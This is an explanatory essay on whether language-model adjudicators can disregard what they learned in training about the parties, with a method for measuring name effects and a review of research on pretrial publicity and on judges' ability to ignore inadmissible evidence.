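# Can an AI adjudicator set aside what it already knows about the parties?

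## What it means to set aside knowledge of a party

An AI adjudicator is a language model that decides a dispute, scores a piece of work, or recommends a decision to the person who signs it. Suppose one gets this invented case. Walmart orders 20,000 folding chairs from Tarnby Seating, a workshop with eleven employees. The chairs arrive nine days late, and Walmart refuses to pay the last $80,000. Tarnby replies that Walmart changed the hinge specification a week before the delivery date. The contract is vague about who is responsible for such a delay. Both sides send in the contract, the emails and a short written argument, and the model has to decide what percentage of the $80,000 Tarnby should get.

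The file consists of what the two companies submitted, but the model also has whatever it learned about Walmart in training. Setting that knowledge aside means deciding as the model would have decided without it, even though the model still has it. Courts ask the same of jurors who have read about the defendant in the newspaper, and researchers have begun to test whether a language model can do it.

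Developers train a language model by making it predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make the right words slightly more likely next time. The model picks up facts about Walmart this way, without anyone entering them, because text about Walmart is easier to predict when the weights somehow encode what the company sells and what its critics hold against it. Papers call the result parametric knowledge or pretrained knowledge. It runs out around the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training text contains little or nothing. Tarnby, with a website and two customer reviews, has left almost no trace. Because this knowledge sits in the same weights that let the model read English, a tribunal can't remove the part about Walmart for a single case.

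Researchers use the term "LLM-as-a-judge" for asking a large language model (LLM) to score, rank or give a verdict on a text. The term became popular among developers who had thousands of chatbot answers to grade and too few people to grade them. The set-up is nearly the same when the text is a legal brief. The prompt contains the instructions and the case file, and the model returns a verdict, usually with reasons.

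### Why decide on the file alone

The oldest reason for courts to set aside what they know about a party is that the party can answer only what it can see. If Walmart loses because the model absorbed years of complaints about big retailers, Walmart's lawyers cannot object that the complaints were wrong or concerned another company. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, treats hearing both sides as a fundamental principle of natural justice, and adds that the decision-maker must be open to persuasion by the parties' arguments. An appeal court also needs the decision to rest on the file, because it has nothing else to check the decision against.

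Examiners and journal editors want knowledge of the author set aside for a slightly different reason. A mark is supposed to measure the script, and a teacher who remembers the student's brilliant last essay is partly marking that essay instead. Editors want a referee's opinion of the paper because they can look up the author's reputation themselves.

A reasonable argument against setting this knowledge aside is that reputation can be evidence. If a company had been in the wrong in nine of its last ten disputes, anyone betting on the eleventh should take that into account. An adjudicator that decides only on the file gives up some of that accuracy so that a party answers for what it did this time. The loss is less clear for a language model than for the bettor, because what the model learned about a company is closer to press coverage than to a record of outcomes, and newspapers don't report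 the invoices that a company pays on time.

The adjudicator needs to set aside only its knowledge about the parties. It still needs to know contract law and roughly how long it takes to refit a hinge. The line between the two kinds of knowledge is not always clear. For example, a belief about how large retailers schedule their deliveries could count as trade knowledge or as an opinion of Walmart.

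### What a name carries

A model may have seen a published case in its training data, including the outcome. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as an appeal judge, calls this "contamination risk". Its test materials came from Spamann and Klöhn's earlier experiment on human judges, which adapted the real prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff. An appeals chamber overturned his conviction in 2013, so a model given his name could recall the outcome without weighing any argument. Spamann and Klöhn had replaced him with invented defendants to vary how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which also removed the easiest cue for recognising the case. But the facts stayed nearly the same, and a model might still recognise those.

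The chairs dispute is new, so no model has seen its outcome. But the model may have learned Walmart's general reputation, perhaps as a hard bargainer or as an efficient firm that keeps good records, and either impression could influence its answer to a close question about who caused a delay.

Knowledge of a party also includes associations with a group, such as sex, ethnicity or nationality, which apply even to people nobody has heard of. Spamann and Klöhn invented two defendants, Ante Horvat, a Croat, and Borislav Vuković, a Serb. Readers know nothing about either man, but many will infer something from the surnames. Tarnby's obscurity therefore protects it only partly, because its owner signs the emails and the model will read the signature. A researcher can rule out knowledge of the case by choosing a dispute that arose after the knowledge cutoff, and can rule out reputation by choosing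 obscure parties, but neither choice prevents the model from drawing associations from the name in a signature.

Walmart might also win because it hired better lawyers. That advantage comes in through the file, so it is a separate problem, and apparently a large one. Suttle and the computer scientist David Lillis had four language models write arguments for both sides of real appeals on which the judges had split, then put randomly matched pairs of arguments to other models acting as judges, 24,000 times. Across 20 models or set-ups, the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time. Hiding every name in the file would leave that untouched. (Whether human judges are any harder to talk round, Suttle notes, is unknown.)

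### Measuring the effect

Reading the model's stated reasons isn't a good test of whether it used what it knows about Walmart. The model computes each word of its answer from the whole prompt, including the names, so a name can make one verdict more likely even if the model never discusses it. The model generates its reasons the same way, and its training text contains many examples of legal reasons that cite clauses and emails. The chairs file has a decent argument for each side, so the model could award Tarnby 60% or 68% and write three sensible paragraphs about the hinge in either case.

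Checking the reasons against the file doesn't help either. Learned Hand, a company whose drafting tool several American courts use or are testing, has software that compares every sentence of a draft order with the sources it cites, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). That check should catch an invented email, but both hinge opinions would pass it.

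So the test has to be a comparison. Run the file many times with the real name, and many times with a neutral placeholder such as "Company A", changing nothing else. The repetition matters, because language models are erratic: Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, in work that Suttle describes, put hard legal questions to models more than once and often got a different answer from the same model, though neither the facts nor the law had changed. Then:

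**Name effect** = average score with the real name − average score with the placeholder

To find out whether an instruction helps, run everything again with a line such as "decide on the file alone and ignore anything you know about the parties", and compute:

**Share removed** = 1 − (name effect with the instruction ÷ name effect without it)

Here are some invented figures for the chairs case. The score is the percentage of the $80,000 that the model awards to Tarnby.

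| | "Walmart" | "Company A" | Name effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 68 | 60 | +8 |
| Told to ignore what it knows | 61 | 58 | +3 |

Without the instruction, Walmart loses 8 points, or $6,400, because of its name. The instruction reduces that loss to 3 points, which removes 1 − 3/8, or about 63%, of the effect.

The placeholder needs its own run under each instruction, because an instruction can change the score for reasons unrelated to Walmart. In this example the instruction also lowered the placeholder score, perhaps because it made the model stricter about proof in general. Comparing 61 with the original placeholder score of 60 would ignore that drop, and would put the remaining effect at only 1 point and the share removed at 88%.

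The share removed can exceed 1. If the Walmart score had fallen to 55 against a placeholder score of 58, the name effect would be −3 and the share removed would be 1.375. The model would have overcorrected, and Tarnby would lose money because its opponent is famous. A negative share means the instruction made the name effect larger. The share is useless if the original effect was close to zero, because the calculation then divides by noise.

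The placeholder "Company A" also has a drawback. It reads like an exam question, and a model may treat exam questions differently from live disputes. An invented but ordinary company name avoids this problem but brings in whatever associations it has.

An average across many parties can hide opposite biases. Suppose the test covers ten famous companies, five that the training text mostly admires and five that it mostly attacks. Suppliers score 8 points too high against the disliked companies and 8 too low against the admired ones. The average name effect is exactly zero, but every verdict is wrong by 8 points. Researchers can report the two groups separately, or average the sizes of the effects and ignore their signs. Random variation alone would make that second average greater than zero, so researchers who use it also need to know how much the score varies when the same file is judged twice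 under the same name.

### Where models already help to decide

The nearest thing to the chairs case is the "AI Arbitrator" of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large private provider of arbitration. It opened in November 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no hearing, and now takes commercial ones as well. Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the AI makes a preliminary decision and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite. The AAA says in the questions and answers on its *AI Arbitrator* page that a human always decides, but its chief technology officer, whom Suttle quotes, described the whole concept as being "to let the AI lead".

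The model almost certainly receives the parties' names. The claimant has to file them with the contract, the exhibits will be full of them, and no rule provides for removing them. The rules do say that the AI and the human "will only consider the position, argument, and evidence" in the submissions. To support this, the human arbitrator must disclose any bias or past relationship with a party, and is removed if a party objects. The AI has no such duty, and it is hard to see what it would disclose. A human reviewer would also struggle to correct the effect of a name, since a draft that awards 68% where 60% was due looks reasonable, and the parties see only the final award.

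*Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, by the American Arbitration Association (AAA), describes the association's models as "constrained to defined corpora" and mentions retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval controls which documents the model reads, but it does not remove what the model learned in training. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the AAA also trained the system on its own past construction awards, so a builder that arbitrates often may appear by name in the training data unless someone removed the names first. There was little early practice to judge this by, because the system had yet to issue an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The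 AI Arbitrator* (2026).

Courts are moving more cautiously, at least officially. Los Angeles County's superior court began a pilot of Learned Hand's tool, which runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in February 2026. Six judges and their research attorneys use it to summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. Court papers carry the parties' names on the first page, and LAist's account mentions no step that removes them. The court told reporters that it tests the tool on motions judges have already decided, though the contract allows live cases. Learned Hand's chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, concedes that the tool may be biased but argues that, unlike a human, it can be tested. He is right about the testing, because nobody can make a human judge decide the same motion two hundred times, with the name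 blanked out in half of them. The company had not published the results of its bias tests when LAist's article appeared.

Unofficial use is probably wider. Suttle cites research from Northwestern University suggesting that 60% of US judges use AI tools in their judicial work, and a judge who pastes a brief into a chatbot also gives it the parties' names. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026) commits judges to AI that supports their decisions without replacing them. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads civil justice there, predicted in an April speech that programs would be able to decide many routine cases "as reliably as human judges", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Routine judicial decision-making "will be informed or directed by machines"* (2026).

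For exams and academic papers, by contrast, hiding names was already the custom. A 2025 study by Cope and colleagues, summarised by Posner and Saran, compared language models with professors at grading exams from leading US law schools and found correlations of up to 0.93. Law schools generally identify exams by number, so a model given the same scripts doesn't receive the students' names. A teacher who uploads a class essay with the student's name at the top does reveal it to the model. In conference reviewing, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added a machine-written review, without a score, to the human reviews of papers submitted to its 2026 meeting. Authors submit without their names, so the model doesn't receive them either, but a paper that builds on several earlier ones from the same laboratory is not very anonymous to a model trained on them.

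## Jurors who have read about the defendant before trial

Courts have long asked jurors to set aside what they know about a party. Aaron Burr, a former US vice-president, argued at his 1807 treason trial that hostile newspaper stories had made an impartial jury impossible. The court replied that a juror could know about the case, and that Burr had to show a bias that would stop the juror from deciding on the evidence. Locatelli (2011), in *Personal Beliefs and Public Print*, notes that this rule has rarely changed since.

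Psychologists have tested the rule since the 1960s. They call the news coverage pretrial publicity, and their standard experiment works like the comparison between "Walmart" and "Company A". Some mock jurors read damaging articles about the defendant and others read something irrelevant. Everyone then sees the same trial, and the researchers compare the verdicts.

### How large the effect is

In a 1999 meta-analysis, Steblay and colleagues statistically combined the results of many studies and found that people who had read negative coverage were more likely to find the defendant guilty. A later master's thesis at Purdue University, *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, combined 98 effects and found the same. It also found that favourable coverage made the defendant seem less guilty.

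Locatelli and two colleagues combined 99 studies and found a correlation of 0.32 between reading negative coverage and judging the defendant guilty, when researchers asked before the trial. Among people who had seen the trial, the correlation was 0.16. If half the jurors read the coverage and half of all verdicts are guilty, a correlation of 0.16 means that 58% of the readers convict, compared with 42% of the other jurors. A correlation of 0.32 would mean 66% compared with 34%. Hearing the evidence therefore seems to remove about half of the effect, although the two averages come from partly different studies.

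Results from individual studies vary widely around that average. Locatelli calculates that the true effect in a given set-up could plausibly lie between −0.22 and 0.55, so an experiment that finds no effect, or even a reversed one, is not unusual. The effect was larger in homicide cases and smaller when the trial materials were more realistic. It was largest when the evidence was moderately strong, as legal scholars had predicted in the 1960s. Their theory was that jurors follow the evidence when it clearly favours one side and draw on other things when it doesn't. The evidence in the chairs dispute doesn't clearly favour either side, so outside knowledge could matter there.

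The effect also appears in civil cases. *Pretrial Publicity and Civil Cases* (Bornstein, Whisenhunt and colleagues, 2002) found that coverage hostile to the defendant made mock jurors more likely to find that defendant liable.

### Instructions and delay

Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990) ran the best-known test of the courts' remedies. Their mock jurors, mostly members of the public eligible for jury service, saw either factual publicity, which covered earlier convictions and inadmissible physical evidence, or emotional publicity, which linked the defendant to a hit-and-run. Some watched the trial straight away and others after a delay. According to Locatelli, the delay reduced convictions among people who had seen the factual publicity but not among those who had seen the emotional publicity. Deliberating as a jury strengthened the effect of publicity. An instruction from the judge to disregard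 the publicity did not reduce the effect of either kind.

Instructions have worked little better in other tests, one of which shows why the placeholder needs its own run. In a second experiment, Bornstein and colleagues told some mock jurors specifically to ignore the publicity. The instruction made jurors less likely to find the defendant liable, but it did so even among those who had read no publicity, and the researchers could not show that it helped those who had read it any more. It apparently made jurors in both groups more cautious.

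Instructions can also increase the bias they are meant to remove. Locatelli had people read a news article that mentioned a confession, a criminal record, a struggle with the police or nothing damaging, and then the transcript of an assault trial. The strongest of her three instructions told them to ignore the coverage and added that such coverage can be unreliable. This instruction led to more guilty verdicts among people who had read about a confession, but stronger instructions did weaken the effect of reading about a criminal record. It is hard to see how a judge could predict which would happen.

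Training jurors beforehand has not worked either, at least in the form that *Trial by Tabloid* (2022) tested. Some participants watched an educational video about bias just before a murder trial, but the coverage they had read roughly nine days earlier influenced them as much as it did the other participants.

### What deliberation does

Courts also hope that jurors will correct one another. *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me* (Ruva and Coy, 2020) tests this well by varying which jurors sat together. The experiment used the trial of Debra Cummings, a babysitter whom California prosecutors charged with killing a nine-month-old boy in 1990. She claimed that he had fallen off a couch while she was in the kitchen.

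The participants were 495 students. About a third read articles that hurt the defendant, including a report that another child had died in her care. Another third read articles that hurt the prosecution by describing the criminal past of the boy's parents and their lack of concern about his injuries. The rest read unrelated crime stories. A week later they all watched 21 minutes of footage from the real trial, which included the judge's instructions, both sides' arguments, four doctors, the parents and Cummings. Everyone gave a private verdict, deliberated for 25 minutes in a jury of four to six, and then gave a second private verdict.

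There were 96 juries in six equal groups. In three groups, all the jurors on a jury had read the same kind of material. In the other three, about half of each jury had read one kind and the rest had read another.

Before deliberation, the coverage moved verdicts in the expected directions. Deliberation then strengthened the bias against the prosecution and weakened the bias against the defendant. Juries made up entirely of people who had read the anti-prosecution articles always acquitted, according to the University of South Florida's *Pretrial Publicity Hinders Prosecutors’ Ability to Prove Guilt*, and their members were less likely to vote guilty after deliberating than before. Jurors who had read the anti-defendant articles also became more lenient, and their final verdicts no longer differed significantly from those of people who had read neither set of articles.

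Ruva and Coy attribute the second result to a known tendency of juries to drift towards acquittal, because discussion reminds people of reasonable doubt. This drift offsets a bias against the defendant and adds to a bias in her favour, even if no juror disregards what they read, so the result probably shouldn't be called a cure. The jurors' impressions support this reading. According to Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*, people who had read the anti-defendant articles gave more biased ratings of the defendant's and the parents' credibility if everyone on their jury had read the same articles.

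Deliberation also spread the bias. Jurors who had read nothing about the case shifted towards acquittal after deliberating with people who had read the anti-prosecution articles. The university reports that these jurors voted not guilty 81% of the time.

The university's announcement draws too strong a conclusion from comparing the 100% acquittal rate with the 38% conviction rate on juries that had read only anti-defendant articles. It concludes that coverage is better at producing acquittals than convictions, but the 38% figure means little without the conviction rate of juries that had read nothing, which the announcement omits. Each group also had only 16 juries, so one jury changes a rate by about six percentage points, and in four of the six groups, between two and four juries failed to reach a verdict.

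In an earlier experiment, by contrast, anti-defendant coverage influenced jurors who had not read it. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Keep Your Bias to Yourself* summarises the study, in which Ruva and Christina Guenther ran 126 juries on the trial of a woman accused of murdering her husband. Juries on which half the members had read the coverage and half had read nothing relevant judged her about as harshly as juries on which everyone had read it. Mixing did reduce the effect of articles attacking the victim. Of the jurors who had read those articles, 74% favoured acquittal before deliberation. After deliberation, the figure was 84% on juries where everyone had read them and 64% on mixed juries.

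In *What Drives a Jury's Deliberation?*, Ruva, Diaz Ortega and O'Grady (2022) analysed the discussions of 63 mock juries to find out how bias spreads. Bias against the defendant spread through slanted discussion of the trial evidence, which makes it difficult for other jurors to catch. A juror who has read nothing about the case hears a colleague argue that the medical testimony looks bad for the defendant, and cannot know that the colleague would have found it less damning before reading about the case. A human arbitrator who reviews an AI's draft award has much the same problem.

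Some studies do support the courts. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, a 2022 review, describes a mock murder trial by Taylor in which negative publicity raised individual guilty verdicts, and deliberation evened out the difference. However, across the studies that Locatelli and her colleagues combined, deliberation did not significantly change the size of the publicity effect. On that evidence, courts have little reason to rely on deliberation to correct for publicity.

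### Why disregarding fails

The best-supported explanation is that early impressions change how people understand later evidence. Jurors make sense of a trial by building a story of what happened, and someone who has read the newspapers starts with part of that story. Suppose a juror knows that another child died in Cummings's care, and so already suspects the babysitter when a doctor testifies that the injury could have had more than one cause. She takes the testimony as support for the prosecution and becomes more suspicious, so she interprets the next ambiguous witness the same way. By the time the judge tells her to ignore the newspapers, she has a view of the medical evidence that feels like her own reading of the testimony, and putting the article out of her mind would not undo it.

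In a study that Locatelli describes, Honess, Charman and Levi (2003) showed people a six-hour re-enactment of an English fraud trial over several days and recorded their thoughts along the way. People who remembered emotional coverage, such as the effect on the victims, were more likely to convict, while remembering purely factual coverage made no difference. People's reasoning during the trial accounted for the link between remembering emotional coverage and convicting.

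Jurors also often remember a fact after forgetting where they learned it, so they can later recall a detail from a newspaper as something a witness said. Ruva, McEvoy and Bryant (2007) asked mock jurors to identify where facts had come from, and found that those who had read the coverage and then deliberated were more likely to mistake it for trial evidence. Jurors who had not deliberated made no such mistakes. The later experiment by Ruva and Guenther also found more of these errors among people who had read about the defendant, but deliberation did not increase or reduce them. The differences in memory were small, so source confusion probably explains less than biased interpretation does.

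The instruction to disregard pretrial information creates a third difficulty. A juror who tries to obey it focuses on the permitted evidence, but according to ironic process theory, a second, unconscious process checks whether the forbidden thought has returned. Because of this checking, trying to suppress the thought can make it come to mind more easily. This seems especially likely with upsetting information.

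All of these explanations assume that jurors try to set aside what they know. An experiment by Kassin and Sommers (1997), also in Locatelli's review, suggests that sometimes they don't. Mock jurors heard a recording of the defendant confessing, which the judge then ruled inadmissible. When the stated reason was that the recording was barely audible, they decided much as if they had never heard it. When the reason was that the police had obtained it illegally, they were more likely to use it, even though the information and the ruling were the same. An illegally recorded confession is still good evidence of guilt, so jurors who care about getting the right answer may use it despite the judge's ruling. Their reasoning would then be the same as the argument from accuracy against setting things aside.

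Kassin and Sommers showed that people can disregard information when they are persuaded it is worthless, which is the most encouraging result in this literature.

### The juror's promise

American law relies heavily on asking jurors whether they can be fair. The questioning of prospective jurors, known as voir dire, is supposed to identify those who can't.

The Supreme Court set out the modern approach in *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961). Newspapers in Indiana had published the defendant's confession and criminal record. *Twitter Taint* (Kistler, 2024) reports that 268 of the 430 prospective jurors had already formed an opinion, and one of them said "he should be hanged". The Court threw out the conviction, but it also held that jurors may know about the case beforehand, as long as their opinions are not so fixed that they cannot judge impartially. Later courts have mostly applied this second holding.

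In *Mu'Min v. Virginia* (1991), a prisoner was accused of murdering a shopkeeper after escaping from a work detail. He submitted 47 articles about the case, some of which mentioned his record and his confession. The Court held that the Constitution did not require the judge to let him ask jurors what they had read. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the former chief executive of Enron objected to being tried in Houston, where the energy company's collapse had badly damaged the economy. The Court rejected his objection, partly because, as *The Sixth Amendment’s Catch-22* (2026) recounts, all the jurors had affirmed on their questionnaires that they could decide on the trial evidence alone.

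*The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias* (Robertson, Yokum and Palmer, 2019) tested whether such an assurance is reliable. Half of the mock jurors read an article that was very damaging to the defendant in a medical malpractice suit, and half read an irrelevant one. After the reading, the researchers used questions drawn from Supreme Court guidance to ask all the jurors whether they could be impartial. The jurors then watched a 32-minute trial, decided whether the defendant had been negligent and, if so, set the damages.

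People who read the damaging article were more likely to find against the defendant, and they awarded higher damages. Yet almost everyone promised to be fair, and those who had read that article were no more likely to admit bias than those who had read the irrelevant one. Admitting bias did not predict verdicts either. When the researchers removed everyone who had admitted bias, as a court would, the damaging article still greatly increased damages.

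A juror may sincerely promise to be fair and still be unable to keep the promise. She would have to notice that the article had affected her, want to correct for it, know how much to correct, and be able to do so. Few people know how much to correct, so they correct too little or too much. Courtroom politeness makes jurors' answers even less reliable. The Jury Expert's *Part I* (2015) quotes a defence lawyer who told a prospective juror in a murder case "You seem like a reasonable person" before asking about keeping an open mind, and few people would say no after that.

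Robertson and colleagues also asked whether the same article would bias *other* jurors, and people readily agreed that it would. But people who had read the irrelevant article were also more willing to suspect others than themselves, so this question may exclude too many jurors without identifying the biased ones.

### Whether real trials show the effect

Jon Bruschke, a communication scholar at California State University, Fullerton, thinks psychologists have greatly exaggerated the problem. Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury’s Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity* reports that he and William Loges found equal conviction rates in federal murder trials with heavy publicity and those with none. Trials with a little publicity had the highest conviction rate. A further study of murder and bank robbery cases in Atlanta, Los Angeles and Detroit gave similar results. However, publicity was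 associated with longer sentences.

Bruschke argues that several features of laboratory experiments inflate the measured effect of pretrial publicity, though he concedes that none would matter much alone. Real trials begin six months to two years after the arraignment, while experimenters usually wait a few weeks at most, which gives people less time to forget. He cites a study in which people read three front-page stories about a drug dealer, and only one person could recall the dealer's name two weeks later. Real trials also last much longer, so the evidence should crowd out what jurors read beforehand. Locatelli's figures give him some support, since more realistic trial materials were associated with smaller effects. He and Loges also argue that remedies that fail individually in experiments might work in combination, which is how courts use them.

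The memory argument is the weakest of these. A juror can forget the dealer's name and still recognise him in the dock. In Kramer, Kerr and Carroll's experiment, a delay weakened the effect of factual publicity but not that of emotional publicity. Forgetting can also add to the problem, because a juror who forgets where a fact came from may think it was presented at trial.

The conviction rates are harder to dismiss, but they don't show that jurors set anything aside. Nobody assigns publicity to cases at random, and Bruschke himself suggests that it may bring defendants more resources. If coverage raises the conviction rate by ten percentage points and better lawyers lower it by ten, the rate stays the same even though the jurors are biased. The measure of publicity was also crude. Locatelli points out that Bruschke and Loges counted articles without recording whether they were hostile.

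Devine and colleagues (2009) studied real trials in Indiana using questionnaires from judges, lawyers and jurors, and did find a link between publicity and verdicts after controlling for the strength of the evidence. The link was significant only in cases where the evidence was of middling strength. This fits the laboratory pattern, and could explain why an average over all federal murder trials shows no link, if most of those trials are not close. Their measure of publicity was rough too, since it relied on the judge's opinion that publicity had been heavy or on whether the court had removed jurors for exposure to it.

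*Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?* (Daftary-Kapur and Penrod, 2014) is the most direct reply to Bruschke. It followed the real trial of three New York police officers charged over the fatal police shooting of Sean Bell. The researchers recruited 115 New Yorkers, who had been free to follow the news for 14 months, and 156 people in Boston, where few knew of the case. They gave the Bostonians five or ten articles that favoured one side. Both groups then followed the trial online as it happened, in six sessions over ten weeks.

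| | Favoured the prosecution | Favoured the defence |
|---|---|---|
| New York, ordinary news coverage | 72.4% | 40.6% |
| Boston, articles chosen by the researchers | 62.8% | 40% |

The figures are the percentages who found the officers guilty on at least one count. The gap was at least as large in New York as in Boston, whereas Bruschke's criticism predicts a smaller one. Both gaps compare coverage slanted in opposite directions, so they should be larger than the effect of reading hostile articles rather than none.

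The New York half is less convincing than it looks. Ken Broda-Bahm, a trial consultant who responded to the article, observed that the researchers seemed to have classified New Yorkers by which side they already favoured. The result could therefore mean only that people who started out biased stayed biased, whatever the cause. The Boston half doesn't have that problem, because the researchers chose what people read, but its participants saw the articles only two weeks before the trial. Broda-Bahm also asked whether anyone had clearly told the participants to set aside what they already knew, and not just to avoid further news. The study is therefore better evidence that publicity has lasting effects than that instructions fail to remove them.

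The two samples do show why a court might move a trial. Eighty-five percent of the New Yorkers were familiar with the Bell case, compared with 5% of the Bostonians, so most jurors in Boston would have nothing to set aside. Courts rarely move trials, partly because of the expense and partly because judges like to try a crime in the community where it happened. *The Sixth Amendment's Catch-22* argues that moving a trial also works less well than it used to, because a video about a case can now reach the whole country within hours.

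## Judges who must ignore evidence they have seen

In a trial without a jury, the judge who rules a piece of evidence inadmissible usually goes on to decide the case. American appeal courts generally presume that the judge ignored that evidence, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand called disregarding evidence a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers.

Judges might still do better than jurors, since they know why the rules exclude certain evidence and have practice in applying them. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) found only one earlier experiment that tested this, by Landsman and Rakos in 1994. In that experiment, inadmissible evidence about a defendant's safety improvements after an accident influenced judges about as much as it influenced ordinary adults. But the judges had read that a colleague ruled the evidence inadmissible, and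 people may resist a restriction more when someone else imposes it.

Wistrich and colleagues therefore had most of their judges make the ruling themselves. They gave written cases to 265 sitting judges at five training conferences. Some judges read a version that contained a forbidden fact, and others read the same case without it.

### The seven cases

| Forbidden fact | Judges | Decision | Without the fact | With the fact |
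|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff would settle for $175,000 | 100 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff demanded $10 million | 75 | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's admission to his lawyer | 81 | Found for plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Complainant's sexual history | 103 | Convicted | 49% | 20% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | 116 | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
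| Disclosures the government promised not to use | 28 | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a search found | 93 | Found the search justified | 24% | 28% |
| Confession after police refused a lawyer | 105 | Convicted | 18% | 21% |

When judges first had to rule on whether they could use the fact, the last column includes only those who ruled that they could not. In the search case, that ruling was itself the decision, so the 28% is a share of all the judges who knew what the search had found.

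The first two rows come from one case, about a teacher who lost his right arm when a delivery company's truck hit him. The company admitted fault, so the judge only had to decide how much to award for his pain and the loss of the arm. In the case, the same judge had also presided over settlement talks before the trial. Some judges were given a low or high demand from those talks, and others were given no figure. The materials reminded all of them that settlement talks are inadmissible. The low demand cut the average award by more than half, and the high one nearly tripled it. A few very large awards exaggerate these differences, but the medians moved too, from $600,000 to $500,000 with the low demand and from $700,000 to $1 million with the high one. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means that people start from an available number and adjust too little.

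In the contract case, a consultant named Jones claimed that a film studio's president had promised him a producer credit over breakfast. The president had since suffered a stroke and could not testify, but a waitress thought she had heard the promise. One group of judges also read a taped conversation in which Jones told his lawyer that he had got nervous and never asked for the credit. Of the 36 judges in that group, 24 ruled that the conversation was privileged, so they could not use it. Only 7 of those 24 found for Jones, compared with 25 of the 45 judges who did not know about the tape.

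The sexual assault case concerned two students at a fraternity party. The defendant said the woman had consented, and he offered testimony from five witnesses about her sexual history, which Arizona law excludes. The 35 judges who excluded this testimony were much less likely to convict than the 55 who never saw it. The witnesses described drunken encounters very similar to the defendant's version of events, so testimony about less similar encounters might have had less effect.

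The result for old convictions is the weakest. A mechanic had lost the use of an arm to a defective machine, and the manufacturer wanted to show that he had swindled elderly people out of their savings, most recently fourteen years earlier. The 61 judges who excluded this evidence awarded 12% less on average than the 43 who hadn't read it, but the difference was only marginally significant.

In the sentencing case, a man convicted of possessing methamphetamine cooperated with prosecutors, who promised not to use what he told them. He revealed that he had helped his cousin make the drug and that the cousin's 15-year-old girlfriend tried out the batches. The prosecutors asked for a longer sentence anyway. Thirteen of 15 judges refused the request, but only 6 of them gave the minimum of 78 months. In the comparison group, 12 of 13 judges gave the minimum, and the researchers left out the other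 judge, who went below it.

In the search case, a police officer smelled what he thought was burnt methamphetamine at a car parked outside a concert. Some judges decided whether to grant a warrant to search the trunk. Others learned that he had already searched it and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a killing that day, and they had to decide whether the evidence was admissible. Both decisions depended on whether the officer had "probable cause", meaning good enough grounds to search before he looked. Knowing what was in the trunk made almost no difference to the judges' answers.

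In the robbery case, the police kept questioning a suspect who had asked twice for a lawyer. Two hours later he wrote a confession that included a detail the police hadn't told him, that the robber had dropped his mask and gun outside the shop. All but one of the 54 judges who read the confession excluded it, and they convicted about as rarely as the 51 judges who never saw it.

### Whether the judges were trying

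These experiments measure how much influence a fact still has after it is excluded, but not what share of its influence exclusion removes, because the researchers told no group to use the evidence. The judges who chose to admit it are a rough substitute. In the contract case, 3 of 12 such judges found for Jones, which suggests that excluding the tape removed only about 14% of its effect. In the assault case, 1 of 13 convicted, which suggests that exclusion removed about 30%. These groups are far too small for the percentages to be reliable, but they offer little sign that a judge's own ruling to exclude evidence did much to protect the verdict.

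Leaving out the judges who admitted the evidence also means the comparison is not fully random. It probably hides some of the effect, because the judges most impressed by the evidence were presumably the most likely to admit it. In the settlement case, the researchers did not leave out any judges for admitting the evidence.

The judges may have been able to ignore the evidence but chosen not to. A judge who has heard Jones admit that he never asked for the credit may not want to rule for him. Wistrich and colleagues reply that this can't explain the settlement case, since no sense of justice would lead judges to award less after a low demand and more after a high one. That is mostly convincing, although a judge might reasonably doubt that a man who would have accepted $175,000 should get $1.4 million.

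### Why the search and the confession had so little effect

The small number of judges may be part of the explanation. The experiment had only a 56.5% chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point change in rulings caused by knowing what the search found, and a 20.5% chance of detecting a 10-point change. The robbery figures are compatible with anything from about 12 points fewer convictions to 18 points more. Still, the confession was so complete that nearly every judge would presumably have convicted if it had been admissible, so even an 18-point increase would mean that the judges had mostly disregarded it. Mock jurors in Kassin and Sommers's experiment were worse at disregarding an illegal recording. After a ruling to disregard it, 55% convicted, compared with 24% of those who never heard about it.

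The finding about searches has since held up in a much larger sample. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, ran three experiments with 900 state and federal judges, who again ruled similarly whether or not they knew what the police had found. That knowledge did distort the judges' estimates of how likely the search had been to turn something up. This is the usual hindsight bias, in which an outcome seems more predictable once it is known, but it somehow did not affect their rulings.

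Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges are careful where an appeal court might overturn them. They find this more plausible than a special concern for constitutional rights, which the search and the confession both involved, because they see no reason for judges to treat a client's talks with a lawyer with any less care. A conviction or a ruling on a search can be appealed, whereas appeal courts rarely change an award for pain, and prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal. This explanation fits all seven cases. But the judges were answering anonymously about invented cases that nobody could appeal, so it works only if their caution had become a habit.

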